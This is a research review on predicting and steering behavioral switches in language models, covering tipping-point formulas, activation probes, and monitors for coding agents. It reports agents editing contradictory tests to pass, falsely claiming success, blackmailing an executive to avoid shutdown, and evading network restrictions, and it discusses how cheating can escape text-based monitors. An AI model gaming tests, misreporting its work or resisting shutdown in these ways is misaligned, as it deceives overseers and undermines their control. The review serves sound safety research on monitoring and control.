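In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo tried to predict a switch within a single response, without first observing any switches. They reduced a language model to one attention head and its text to a few symbols. Each symbol is a vector that represents a kind of content, with A for a neutral prompt, B for desirable output and D for undesirable output.

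The head takes the dot product of the latest symbol's vector with the vector of every symbol so far. It turns these dot products into weights that add up to one, with larger dot products getting exponentially larger weights, and uses the weights to average the symbols' vectors. It then outputs the symbol whose vector has the largest dot product with this average, adds that symbol to the text, and repeats the process.

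Johnson and Huo's *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example with A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500). The dot product of A with B is 0.314 and with D is 0.171, so the head begins with B. But the dot product of B with itself is 0.672, which is less than its dot product with D, 0.710. Each B in the text therefore slightly reduces B's advantage over D.

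We can find when the output switches from B to D by adding up each symbol's contribution. The prompt gives B a lead over D of 0.143 × e^0.314, or 0.196. Each B in the text reduces that lead by 0.038 × e^0.672, or 0.074. B still leads by 0.048 after two Bs, but D leads by 0.026 after three, so the head outputs A B B B D. The dot product of D with itself is 1.0, so each new D strengthens D and the output does not return to B.

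The number of Bs before the switch is

n* = (A·B − A·D)e^(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B)e^(B·B)],

rounded up to a whole number. In the example this gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3. If A·D is larger than A·B, the undesirable output starts immediately. If A favors B and B·B is larger than B·D, the switch never comes, because every B then reinforces the lead of B.

A delayed switch requires the vector D to be longer than B. If they had the same length, B·D could not exceed B·B, whatever the angle between them. The formula therefore depends heavily on the vectors' lengths, not only on how similar their meanings are.

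For longer prompts, the numerator becomes a sum over all the symbols in the prompt. Using A twice doubles 2.65 to 5.3, so the head produces six Bs before the first D. A symbol perpendicular to both B and D adds nothing. Johnson and Huo therefore conclude that politeness toward a chatbot has almost no effect on when it switches. They assume that words such as "please" are nearly perpendicular to the subject matter, but did not test this in a language model.

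They also describe the switch point as "hard-wired" from the start of a response, since the prompt and the training fix every term. That is true of their simplified head, which always takes the highest-scoring symbol. If the head sampled its output at random, an early D could bring the switch forward. The formula matched their simulations exactly, but this only confirms the algebra, because the simulated head followed the same rules as the derivation.

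### From one head to many layers

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the argument to a stack of layers. They again consider a text that consists of A followed by Bs. Each layer adds a weighted average of the text so far to the vector that is already there, so the latest vector r is always a blend of A and B. The next output changes from B to D when r crosses

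r · (D − B) = 0.

This is a flat activation boundary with a single direction, D − B, and a threshold of zero. The position of r depends on the prompt's share of the blend, which falls as Bs accumulate. In the single-head example, D overtakes B when A's share drops below 21%. A's share is 26% after two Bs and 19% after three.

Extra layers delay the switch in this model because each one carries more of the prompt into every later position. The delay keeps growing with the number of layers if attention spreads evenly over the text, but layers beyond the first few make little difference if each position attends to only a few others.

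To get these formulas, Huo and Johnson left out layer normalization (which rescales activations), feedforward blocks, token order, and the matrices that a trained head uses to compare and transform tokens. Leaving out the feedforward blocks may be especially serious, since holding their outputs fixed in GPT-2 Large eliminated its activation plateaus. The theory can still be useful if measured activations already include the effects of the missing parts, so Huo and Johnson tested it on trained models using activations from the second-to-last layer.

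### Testing the formula on trained models

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. They obtained B and D for each question by averaging the activations of six phrases for each side, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They then predicted whether the switch to undesirable output would be immediate or delayed.

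The formula was right in 15 of the 16 cases that were not close to the boundary. Including the two close cases, it was right in 16 of 18, while always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. The test covers only two broad classes of timing, so it does not show that the formula can predict how many sentences will come before a switch.

The predictions and outcomes were not independent. The formula predicts an immediate switch if the activation after one generated token has a larger dot product with D than with B. The researchers recorded the actual switch at the first token where the activation met this same condition. A prediction of an immediate switch is therefore almost guaranteed to be correct.

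As a separate check on the text itself, Claude and the researchers classified 704 generated sentences. In 16 of the 18 cases, their labels agreed with the activations on whether undesirable content appeared. Both disagreements involved sentences such as "The Earth is not flat", whose activations resemble those of the opposite claim. Off-topic and garbled sentences, which models this small often produce, also counted as undesirable, so the agreement is not specific to false or harmful answers.

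Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added Pythia 12B, which brought the total to 19 correct predictions out of 21. They compare this with the 50% expected from guessing. That baseline is too low, because making the same prediction every time would have been correct in 72% of the earlier cases. The 21 cases also come from only three questions and three model families, so they provide less evidence than 21 unrelated cases would.

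The same study followed the flat-Earth question through the 36 layers of Pythia 12B. In the first few layers, the question's average activation was slightly on the side of "The Earth is round". It then crossed to the other side, and its dot product with D − B grew to 405 times its early size. For a question about the capital of France, the corresponding dot product grew only 25-fold. Some growth is expected even if the directions stay the same, because activations five times as long give dot products 25 times as large. The change of side is therefore better evidence than the growth that the layers build the preference rather than inherit it from the input. However, the model processed the question and the example phrases as a single text, so attention may have mixed information between them.

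Johnson and Huo also analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The best predictor of whether the next turn would be undesirable was the share of earlier content that was undesirable, while the length of the conversation hardly mattered. The formula predicts this pattern, since each D in the text makes more D likely. But any model that tends to continue the content and tone of a conversation would also produce it, so the finding is weak evidence for the dot-product mechanism.

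### What a single head leaves out

Johnson and Huo tested whether the single-head result holds when the missing components are added. They put the vectors for A, B and D into a complete transformer layer with ten heads, layer normalization and a feedforward block, and ran it with 50 sets of random weights. The simplified head switched at step 4. The complete layer switched at step 5 in 40 of the 50 versions and at step 5.1 on average. The switch therefore still occurs with these components, but a layer with trained weights might behave differently. For example, training could strongly bias the feedforward block toward one kind of output.

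In a trained model, individual heads can work against the final output. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, used an earlier version of the physicists' theory to examine the 144 heads of GPT-2. For 20 factual prompts, such as one about the capital of Germany, they calculated how far each head's output favored the right word over a wrong one. The head that best predicted how far the whole model favored the right word had a correlation of −0.70 with it, so this head tended to push hardest against the right word when the model favored that word most. With 144 heads and only 20 prompts, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about one time in ten if the heads were independent.

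Bhattacharjee and Lee then removed heads while the model completed a sentence about what cows eat. GPT-2 initially scored the right word 0.85 below the wrong one. Removing the most predictive head widened the gap only to 0.88, while removing a control head widened it to 1.72. This result suggests that a head's correlation with the output is a poor guide to its influence, although the study's abstract presents the ablations as confirming a causal link. A formula for one head might still approximate the combined effect of many, as Johnson and Huo intend, but it does not identify an actual head that causes the switch.

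### A rise before a change of topic

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) looked for signs of an upcoming switch in a model's activations as it writes. They asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could. People tend to name several related animals, such as farm animals, before moving on to another category, and so did the models. The researchers counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. The average run within a category lasted only two to three animals.

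This resembles the task of the agents that leave a patch as its rewards shrink. Leckie and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to see which animals a model was close to naming. This method translates an activation in a middle layer into the words it tends to lead to. They took the 25 words with the highest scores and counted those that belonged to the current category and had not yet appeared in the list. As this count fell, a switch became more likely. In Gemma 2 9B, the count from the early and middle layers predicted switches better than the number of unnamed animals in the whole category. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had no significant advantage.

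The lens also gave some information about the next category. The score for a word such as "water" rose before a model began to name water animals. But scores for unrelated categories rose too, and didn't clearly drop until the switch. The scores were therefore better at predicting that a switch was near than at predicting which category would come next.

Leckie and colleagues then looked for a single direction that would predict any change of category. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components and fitted a linear probe to separate the moments before a switch from those before another animal in the same category. They tested the probe on categories not used to fit it. In Gemma 2 9B, the best AUROC was 0.72 one token before the switch and 0.87 at the switch.

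An AUROC of 0.72 would produce many false alarms. Gemma switched category after 29% of its animals. If the probe's scores followed bell curves of equal width before switches and before other animals, a threshold that caught 70% of the switches would also flag 38% of the other cases, and more than half of the alarms would be false. The figure of 0.87 is less useful for prediction because it applies when the new animal is already in the text.

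In all five models, the average projection on this direction rose as a switch approached. The average could hide sudden jumps in individual runs, as it can with dose-response curves. The direction may also partly encode how many animals the model has already named in the category. That count rises with each animal, and a switch becomes more likely as the category runs out.

Steering showed that the direction affects switching as well as predicting it. At layer 26 of Gemma 2 9B, pushing the activations along the direction raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.07. Equally large pushes in random directions gave rates of 0.29 and 0.32. In the published sample from the run with fewer switches, the model kept returning to goats, cows and other farm animals it had already named, so part of the fall in switching may reflect repetition rather than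 a more thorough search of the category.

The effect also depended on the layer and the model. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, pushing in either direction made switches more frequent, with rates of 0.75 and 0.62. In Llama 3.1 8B, the normal rate was 0.32. No push lowered it below 0.28, and random pushes often raised it a lot. Layer 26 of Gemma gives good evidence that one direction can be used to both raise and lower the switching rate, but it is among the clearest cases in the study.

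### What each method needs and how early it warns

The methods differ in how much researchers have to know before they can make a prediction:

| Method | What it needs in advance | When the prediction is available | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of examples and steering (Bigelow and colleagues) | Answers to the same kind of question at many steering strengths and numbers of examples | Before anyone writes the prompt | The average number of examples at which the behavior reaches 50% |
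| Tipping-point formula (Johnson and Huo) | Activations for phrases typical of each kind of output | After the first generated token | Whether undesirable output comes at once, later or never |
| Direction for changes of category (Leckie and colleagues) | Activations from about 100 lists with labeled switches | One token before the switch, with a weaker signal a few animals earlier | Whether the next animal belongs to a new category |

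The model of examples and steering gives the earliest and most accurate predictions, but only after researchers have made the same language model switch many times on the same task. It would suit a developer who wants to know how long a prompt can get before a known behavior takes over. The tipping-point formula needs only example phrases, so it could in principle cover a behavior nobody has observed, but it has the weakest support. The direction for changes of category is the only one of the three that researchers have both read before a switch and used to change how often switches happen, but it gives little warning and is often wrong.

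All three methods require someone to define the two behaviors in advance, which is harder for an agent that can fail in unexpected ways. Random sampling also limits them, because they can give early warning of a switch only if its probability starts to rise before it happens and the rise is detectable in the activations.

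## Warning signs before coding agents cheat

A monitor can warn that a coding agent is about to cheat only if something in the agent's activations changes several turns earlier. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found such a change in Qwen3.6-27B and weaker or different patterns in two other language models. They measured how badly a task was going and checked whether this predicted cheating, rather than training a probe on examples of cheating.

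### A direction built from everyday stories

The researchers had each model write short stories and dialogues about 50 tasks, such as tuning a neglected piano, growing tomatoes in poor soil or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some, each attempt worked roughly as expected. In others, fixes failed or broke something else, and the remaining work grew. The models were told not to use emotional language or state how the task was going, so a reader had to infer this from the events. The researchers then took the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of story, which gave a direction they call task badness.

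They then tested whether the direction responds to failure. They showed the models failing test output, followed by a sentence with how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the tests had taken. The projection rose with the number of failures and leveled off at about ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction does not simply track large numbers.

### The rise before the first test edit

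The bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests came from a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. An honest agent should report the conflict and accept failure. The researchers compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated, 48 in which it failed honestly and 20 on a solvable version of the task.

They lined up the cheating runs at the first edit to the test file, and the honest failures at the turn when cheating runs typically made that edit. For each turn, they averaged the projection over the tokens Qwen wrote and expressed it as a percentage of the activation's length. In the cheating runs, the projection rose from 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before the edit, compared with a rise of only 0.2 percentage points in the honest failures. The two groups separated about five turns before the edit.

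The signal peaked at 6.5% one turn after the edit, when Qwen was reasoning about editing the tests. It then fell to 0.8% over the last three turns, close to its level on the solvable version. In the honest failures, it was still 5.6% at the end. At least in Qwen, cheating therefore ended the state that had built up before it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning could strengthen the path from this state to cheating if it rewards the cheating.

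A fixed threshold would make a poor alarm because 73% of the honest failures also reached the level at which other runs cheated. The change within a run was more informative. In 85% of the cheating runs, the projection was higher in the three turns before the edit than ten to twenty turns before it. The size of this rise separated cheating runs from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.77.

These two results are not directly comparable. The 73% is the share of runs that reached the level at any turn, while the AUROC is based on the rise at one chosen turn per run. For the cheating runs, the researchers could choose that turn only because they already knew when the edit happened. An alarm that checked for a rise at every turn would have many more chances to go off by mistake.

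Comparing a run with its own earlier readings still makes sense, because runs start from different levels. A monitor can store those readings even if the network does not. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret task badness as pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no particular level that triggers it.

### Where the pattern weakens

In Gemma-4-31B, task badness also rose before cheating on an ImpossibleBench task, but the gap at the first test edit was smaller than in Qwen. Gemma showed no such build-up on CheatBench, in which an agent writes a business document that a reviewer keeps rejecting. The agent can cheat by opening and copying a competitor's document. Most runs that cheated did so after no more than one rejection, which left little time for pressure to build. The instructions were also ambiguous about whether the agent was allowed to open the competitor's document, and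 Gemma's reasoning did not clearly treat doing so as wrong.

GPT-OSS-20B differed more. The researchers gave it programming problems along with a function that returned the answer, and told it to solve the problems itself. When it called the function, task badness was high throughout the run and didn't rise before the call. Task badness was also high in runs that failed honestly. The direction therefore distinguished GPT-OSS's cheating runs from its honest successes but not from its honest failures, which is the harder and more useful comparison. Qwen's task badness did rise before it cheated on these problems, but only five of its runs cheated.

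A warning sign found in one model may therefore mean something else in another. Even for Qwen, the detailed comparison covers only one or two tasks, so the figure of five turns may not apply to other tasks.

### Pushing against task badness

To test whether the state affects cheating, the researchers subtracted the direction from Qwen's activations at one layer on every token it wrote. They measured the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, the results were:

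| Strength | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that cheated | 97% | 83% | 39% | 10% | 0% |

The cheating rate falls fastest in the middle, but the first three steps lower the log-odds by nearly equal amounts (1.9, 2.0 and 1.8). The response is therefore gradual, with no sign of a sharp boundary. The steering was much stronger than the natural change. At this slope, a push as large as the natural rise of 2.3 percentage points would multiply the odds of cheating by only about 1.4, raising a 50% chance to 59%. Steering at a single layer may understate the state's full effect, but natural variation along this direction probably explains only part of the cheating.

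At −0.25, Qwen still identified the contradiction between the tests. It submitted honest fixes for longer, and in the runs where it still cheated, the median first edit moved from turn 45 to turn 62. It might also have cheated in some of the other runs if it had not reached the submission limit.

The result at −0.5 is much less encouraging, because Qwen stopped cheating largely as a result of no longer recognizing its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after receiving output that said it had failed. Among runs without cheating, Qwen pointed out the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, but in only 10% at −0.5. It still solved the original version of the task in all 20 attempts, but that version could not reveal the problem, because Qwen would be right to believe that those tests had passed.

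Adding the direction at a strength of +0.25 had the opposite effect, raising the share of runs in which Qwen cheated on one task from 41% to 87%. Steering could also lower Gemma's cheating rate on an impossible task from 42% to 20% or raise it to 56%, but it had no clear effect on CheatBench.

In GPT-OSS, subtracting the task-badness direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. Subtracting one random direction left the rate unchanged, but subtracting another lowered it to 0.7% by making the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. The effect is therefore not specific to task badness.

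### Desperation as a warning sign

Anthropic found that desperation rises in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations before the model cheats on an impossible coding task. Steering the model toward desperation made cheating more common, and steering it toward calm made cheating less common, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* (2026). In some cases, the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A monitor that looked only for distress in the text would have missed these cases, which is a reason to monitor activations too. Anthropic proposed using spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning.

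The same study tested an email assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the assistant resorted to blackmail in 22% of cases. Steering it toward desperation and away from calm raised this to 72%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0%. The experiment used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely behaves this way. Goldenberg and Gross doubt that such patterns amount to emotions and suggest that they represent emotional concepts instead, but a monitor only needs the patterns to predict behavior.

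Anthropic saw similar patterns in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its system card (a report published with a new model) describes how the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. Desperation rose as attempts failed, dropped when the model settled on proving only a trivial case, and later spiked when the model briefly doubted that this would work. In another run, a broken tool returned no output over 847 attempts. Desperation built up gradually as the model tried increasingly unusual workarounds, but in the end the model apologized for having no answer. An alarm for desperation would probably have gone off in both runs, though the model falsely claimed success only in the first. Anthropic saw desperation or frustration rise before reward hacking in some cases, but these examples do not show how often such a rise leads to cheating.

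Calm is not a reliable sign of safety. Steering Claude Mythos Preview toward peaceful or relaxed states made it deliberate less and act more destructively, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of the system card.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the two warning signs by building a desperation direction for Qwen. Steering with it at −0.25 lowered cheating from 97% to 64%, while the task badness direction lowered it to 39%. A direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%, and one for nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, lowered it to 83%. A random direction had no effect.

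They also split task badness into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder. At the same strength, steering against the emotional part alone lowered cheating to 33%, while steering against the remainder lowered it only to 70%. The emotional part's rise also separated cheating runs from honest failures slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.75. A mixture of negative emotions therefore seems more closely tied to Qwen's cheating than desperation alone, though the remainder also carries some of the signal.

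### Monitors trained on cheating itself

Researchers can look for cheating directly when they have labeled examples of it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used 103 long runs of Qwen3.5-27B on impossible coding tasks, and 42 of those runs ended in cheating. Another language model labeled sentences in the agent's reasoning that moved toward cheating and sentences that rejected it. The difference between the two sets of sentences gave a direction to monitor.

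The researchers then tried to predict whether the agent's next action would be a cheating edit. The highest projection in the reasoning just before the action was a better predictor than the average projection, even with controls for the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions. This may be because a short spike barely raises the average. If 19 tokens have a projection of 0 and one has a projection of 10, the average is only 0.5. These spikes help predict the agent's next action, whereas task badness builds over several turns.

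Such a direction can also reflect how close the agent is to acting. Sentences that move toward cheating and sentences that reject it both tend to come near the end of a stretch of reasoning, but those that reject it are more closely associated with submitting and stopping. A low reading may therefore partly reflect that the agent is about to finish. Confounds like this are hard to remove completely.

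Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, monitored single replies instead of agents. They trained two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained linear probes on a compressed form of the activations to tell which version had produced a token. For a new reply, the monitor averages the probabilities of cheating that the probes assign to the tokens in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning, over several layers. It flags the reply if the average is at least 0.5.

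The researchers tested the monitor on versions it had never seen, trained with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. They compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the replies using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged replies that were cheating with the share of cheating replies that the monitor flagged. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

In Llama, the probability of cheating was highest early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. A monitor that stopped reading early might therefore work for Llama but miss the signal in Qwen. Averaging over the whole reasoning avoids this problem, but the monitor then can't decide until the reasoning ends.

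Wilhelm and colleagues mainly show that a monitor can recognize a model that training has pushed toward cheating. Their classifiers learned to distinguish two trained versions of a model, so they may also respond to differences in style unrelated to cheating. The researchers did not follow an agent that works honestly for 40 turns and then starts cheating.

### Precursors during training

Other warning signs appear during reinforcement learning. They can alert developers that a model is becoming more likely to cheat, but they cannot predict when a finished agent will switch. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with flawed tests. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that evaluated as equal to any expected answer.

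At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used, if any. Other language models scored the answers. The model could assess correctness by about training step 27, predict whether the tests would accept a solution by step 47, and explain loopholes by step 103. It began cheating frequently at about step 164, when at least 25% of its own solutions cheated at each of two consecutive checks.

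A combined score measured how often the model did well on all three questions when shown a cheating solution. It passed 0.35 about 40 steps before frequent cheating began. The score also predicted later cheating among versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, those with the lowest scores cheated 5% of the time, and those with the highest scores cheated 37%.

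The ability to cheat remained after training stopped rewarding it. When the researchers switched to complete tests partway through training, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests, cheating became frequent again within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps the first time.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions for the three abilities in the model's activations. Probes predicted high scores on the model's own assessments with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and the signals appeared in the activations a few steps before they appeared in its answers. Ablating all three directions lowered cheating by 26 percentage points and coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%. It also increased ordinary failures on the training tests.

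The researchers computed these directions at step 200, after frequent cheating had begun, so a developer could not have used them for an early warning in the same training run. Directions from an earlier run might work, and the three questions don't require directions.

### From a score to an alarm

A developer who wants to use any of these scores as an alarm has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cheating and gives earlier warning, but causes more false alarms. On average, Qwen's task badness rose by about 0.23 percentage points per turn before the first edit. If every run rose evenly at that rate, an alarm set at a rise of 1 point would go off between five and six turns before the edit, and one set at 2 points would go off about one turn before. Real runs fluctuate, so a small rise will often be noise.

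How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that actually cheat. Suppose an alarm catches 80% of cheating runs and goes off in 5% of honest ones, and 1% of runs cheat. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 cheat and 80 of these set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 honest runs, 495 also set it off. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are therefore correct. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

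where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the base rate.

Real base rates vary enormously. Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions to take shortcuts in about 0.05% of training episodes, according to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*. On impossible coding problems, it cheated 20% of the time even when the prompt discouraged this, according to *Section 4a*, another summary of its system card. Qwen3.5-27B cheated in 27% of test runs on the impossible tasks used by Meek and colleagues. The same alarm would give very different results at these rates:

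| Share of runs that cheat | 0.05% | 1% | 20% | 27% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.8% | 14% | 80% | 86% | 94% |

The last column represents a test set with equal numbers of cheating and honest runs, like the Qwen comparison, which had 48 of each. An alarm that performs very well on such a set could still be wrong more than 99% of the time when it goes off at the lowest base rate.

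The example also assumes a much better detector than task badness. If the scores of cheating and honest runs follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of cheating runs with 5% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.96. With an AUROC of 0.77, an alarm that catches 80% also goes off in about 42% of honest runs. If 1% of runs involve cheating, only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Raising the threshold until only 5% of honest runs set it off would catch only about 27% of cheating runs.

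Checking at every turn makes false alarms even more common. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 90% of honest runs would have at least one within 45 turns, which is when unsteered Qwen typically first edited the tests. Readings on neighboring turns are related, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer should still set the false-alarm rate for whole runs rather than single turns.

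It is hard to know in advance how often agents will misbehave in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment that emerged in later cybersecurity incidents. Its tests now include a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope, much like the impossible coding tasks.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. In the example with a 1% base rate, the alarm narrows 10,000 runs to 575 and raises the share that involve cheating from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7. Suppose a second monitor then reads the transcripts of those 575 runs, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. That would leave about 72 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about 59% would be correct. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and a transcript full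 of failed attempts could cause the same mistake in both.

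## Steering across a boundary to control behavior

Controlling a behavior by steering requires choosing a direction, a strength and a time to steer. A bad choice of any one can make the steering fail even when the other two are right. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen against task badness, moderate steering made it cheat less, but doubling the strength in the same direction left it largely unable to detect that its tests were failing.

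### How hard to push

*Leverage Is Not Reach* offers a theory of how strong steering should be in a very simple case, a push along the direction that a single neuron writes into the residual stream. The push has to be strong enough to flip the behavior but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

Let r be the residual stream at one layer, v the neuron's direction, and t the amount of it that the experimenter adds, so that the new activation is r + tv. Later parts of the network rescale this activation before using it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. The push therefore matters only through the angle between r + tv and v. For most neurons, v is nearly at right angles to r, so r and tv are the two short sides of a right triangle and r + tv is the long side. If the dose g is the length of the push relative to the original activation,

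g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖,

then the cosine of the angle is

t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²).

The cosine rises almost in proportion to the dose at first and then flattens:

| Dose g | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The behavior flips at one cosine, called the trigger, and the text collapses into repetition or nonsense at another, called the ceiling. According to the control-window law, a neuron can control a behavior coherently exactly when the trigger is below the ceiling. For the neuron that makes Llama multiply instead of add, the trigger is about 0.3 and the ceiling about 0.84. A neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches replies from English to Chinese has nearly the same window, from 0.32 to 0.84. Both behaviors flip when the push is about a third as long as the activation, and the text collapses when the push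 is about one and a half times as long. None of the ten random neurons tested in each of the two layers produced either switch.

Ceilings differ between models. In tests on 24 random neurons per model, the text collapsed at an average dose of 1.37 to 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, which gives cosine ceilings of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma 3 4B collapsed at a dose of only 0.31, so its ceiling is about 0.30. If switching arithmetic or language in Gemma took a cosine of about 0.3, no steering strength would switch the behavior without collapsing the text.

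Gemma is probably fragile because almost all of its residual stream's length lies along one dimension. A push that is short compared with the whole activation can still overwhelm the values in the other dimensions, which hold most of the useful information. Gemma also rescales the output of each feedforward block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits what one neuron can do by itself. Even when the experimenter forced four neurons to extreme values, none raised the cosine above 0.19.

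The measured trigger also depends on how much of the reply the experimenter reads. With the language neuron, Chinese appeared from the first token at a cosine of 0.28, but only after about 96 tokens at 0.20. The arithmetic switch never appeared before the eighth token at any steering strength, so a test of only the next token would have missed the arithmetic neuron.

The law's inequality is close to a definition, since coherent control just means that the behavior flips while the text is still intact. It is predictive only if someone can work out the trigger and the ceiling in advance. The study tried this on 15 other refusal-related neurons, forecasting whether each had a usable window. The forecast was right for 11, but answering "yes" every time would have been right for 10, so this is hardly any evidence that the law can identify controllable neurons.

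The forecasts of the ceiling were more informative. They were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. But an error in the cosine can correspond to a larger error in the dose, because the curve is flat near the top. A ceiling of 0.84 corresponds to a dose of 1.55, and a ceiling of 0.70 to 0.98. The study gives no way to calculate the trigger from the weights, so it has to be measured. The law is most useful as a common scale for strength and as a rough warning of where the text will collapse.

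### Which direction to push along

Even at a reasonable strength, a steering vector can move some answers the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and behavior. Each vector was the average difference in activations across 250 pairs of examples, one showing the behavior and one not. The vectors worked on average, but they moved the answers to about a third of the test questions in the opposite direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behavior.

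Braun found that steering vectors had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way when the training pairs were consistent, meaning that their activation differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1) for one behavior, and (2, 3) and (2, −3) for another. Both sets average to (2, 0), so the steering vectors are identical, but each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with the average for the first behavior and only 0.55 for the second.

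The separation between the two classes of examples also mattered. Braun projected the activations onto the steering vector and calculated

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections with and without the behavior, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. Behaviors with a high d′ were easier to steer. Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents a behavior, which a single straight direction may approximate badly.

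Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They measured steerability as how fast a model's preference shifted as they increased the steering strength. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and was still 0.74 after they adjusted for differences between datasets or between layers.

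The number of dimensions across which the differences between pairs were spread predicted steering success much less well, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39. A behavior whose differences span few dimensions is therefore not necessarily easy to steer. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true direction, the signal-to-noise ratio was high when the average difference was close to that direction, which may explain why the ratio predicts success. Both studies are correlational and use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that increasing the separation would make steering work, or that the same measures predict success in longer text.

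A small part of the steering vector may cause much of the damage. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied how steering changes the probability of a token that starts the desired response. They computed the curvature of the loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) along different directions. High curvature means the effect of a push in that direction changes quickly as the push grows. They called the 15 directions with the highest curvature sharp and subtracted the part of the steering vector along them.

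That part held only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Removing 5% makes the vector 2.5% shorter and leaves it with a cosine of √0.95, or 0.97, with the original. But a part this small can still account for most of curvature's contribution to the loss, which is half the curvature times the squared length. If a vector of length one has 4% of its squared length along a direction with curvature 100 and the rest along directions with curvature 1, the small part contributes 2 and the rest contributes 0.48.

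Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviors, at three layers each. When they steered along the sharp part alone, the model favored the undesired response on 53% to 100% of inputs across all 36 conditions. Steering along random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, which weakens the evidence that the sharp part specifically reverses the intended effect.

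The results of removing the sharp part are more convincing. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 tests on longer text. In Qwen, for example, a vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned version raised it to between 88% and 98%. If the cleaning had only weakened the vector, the rate should have moved back toward 78% without passing it. On one Llama task, however, the score was best after removing five directions and worse after removing 25.

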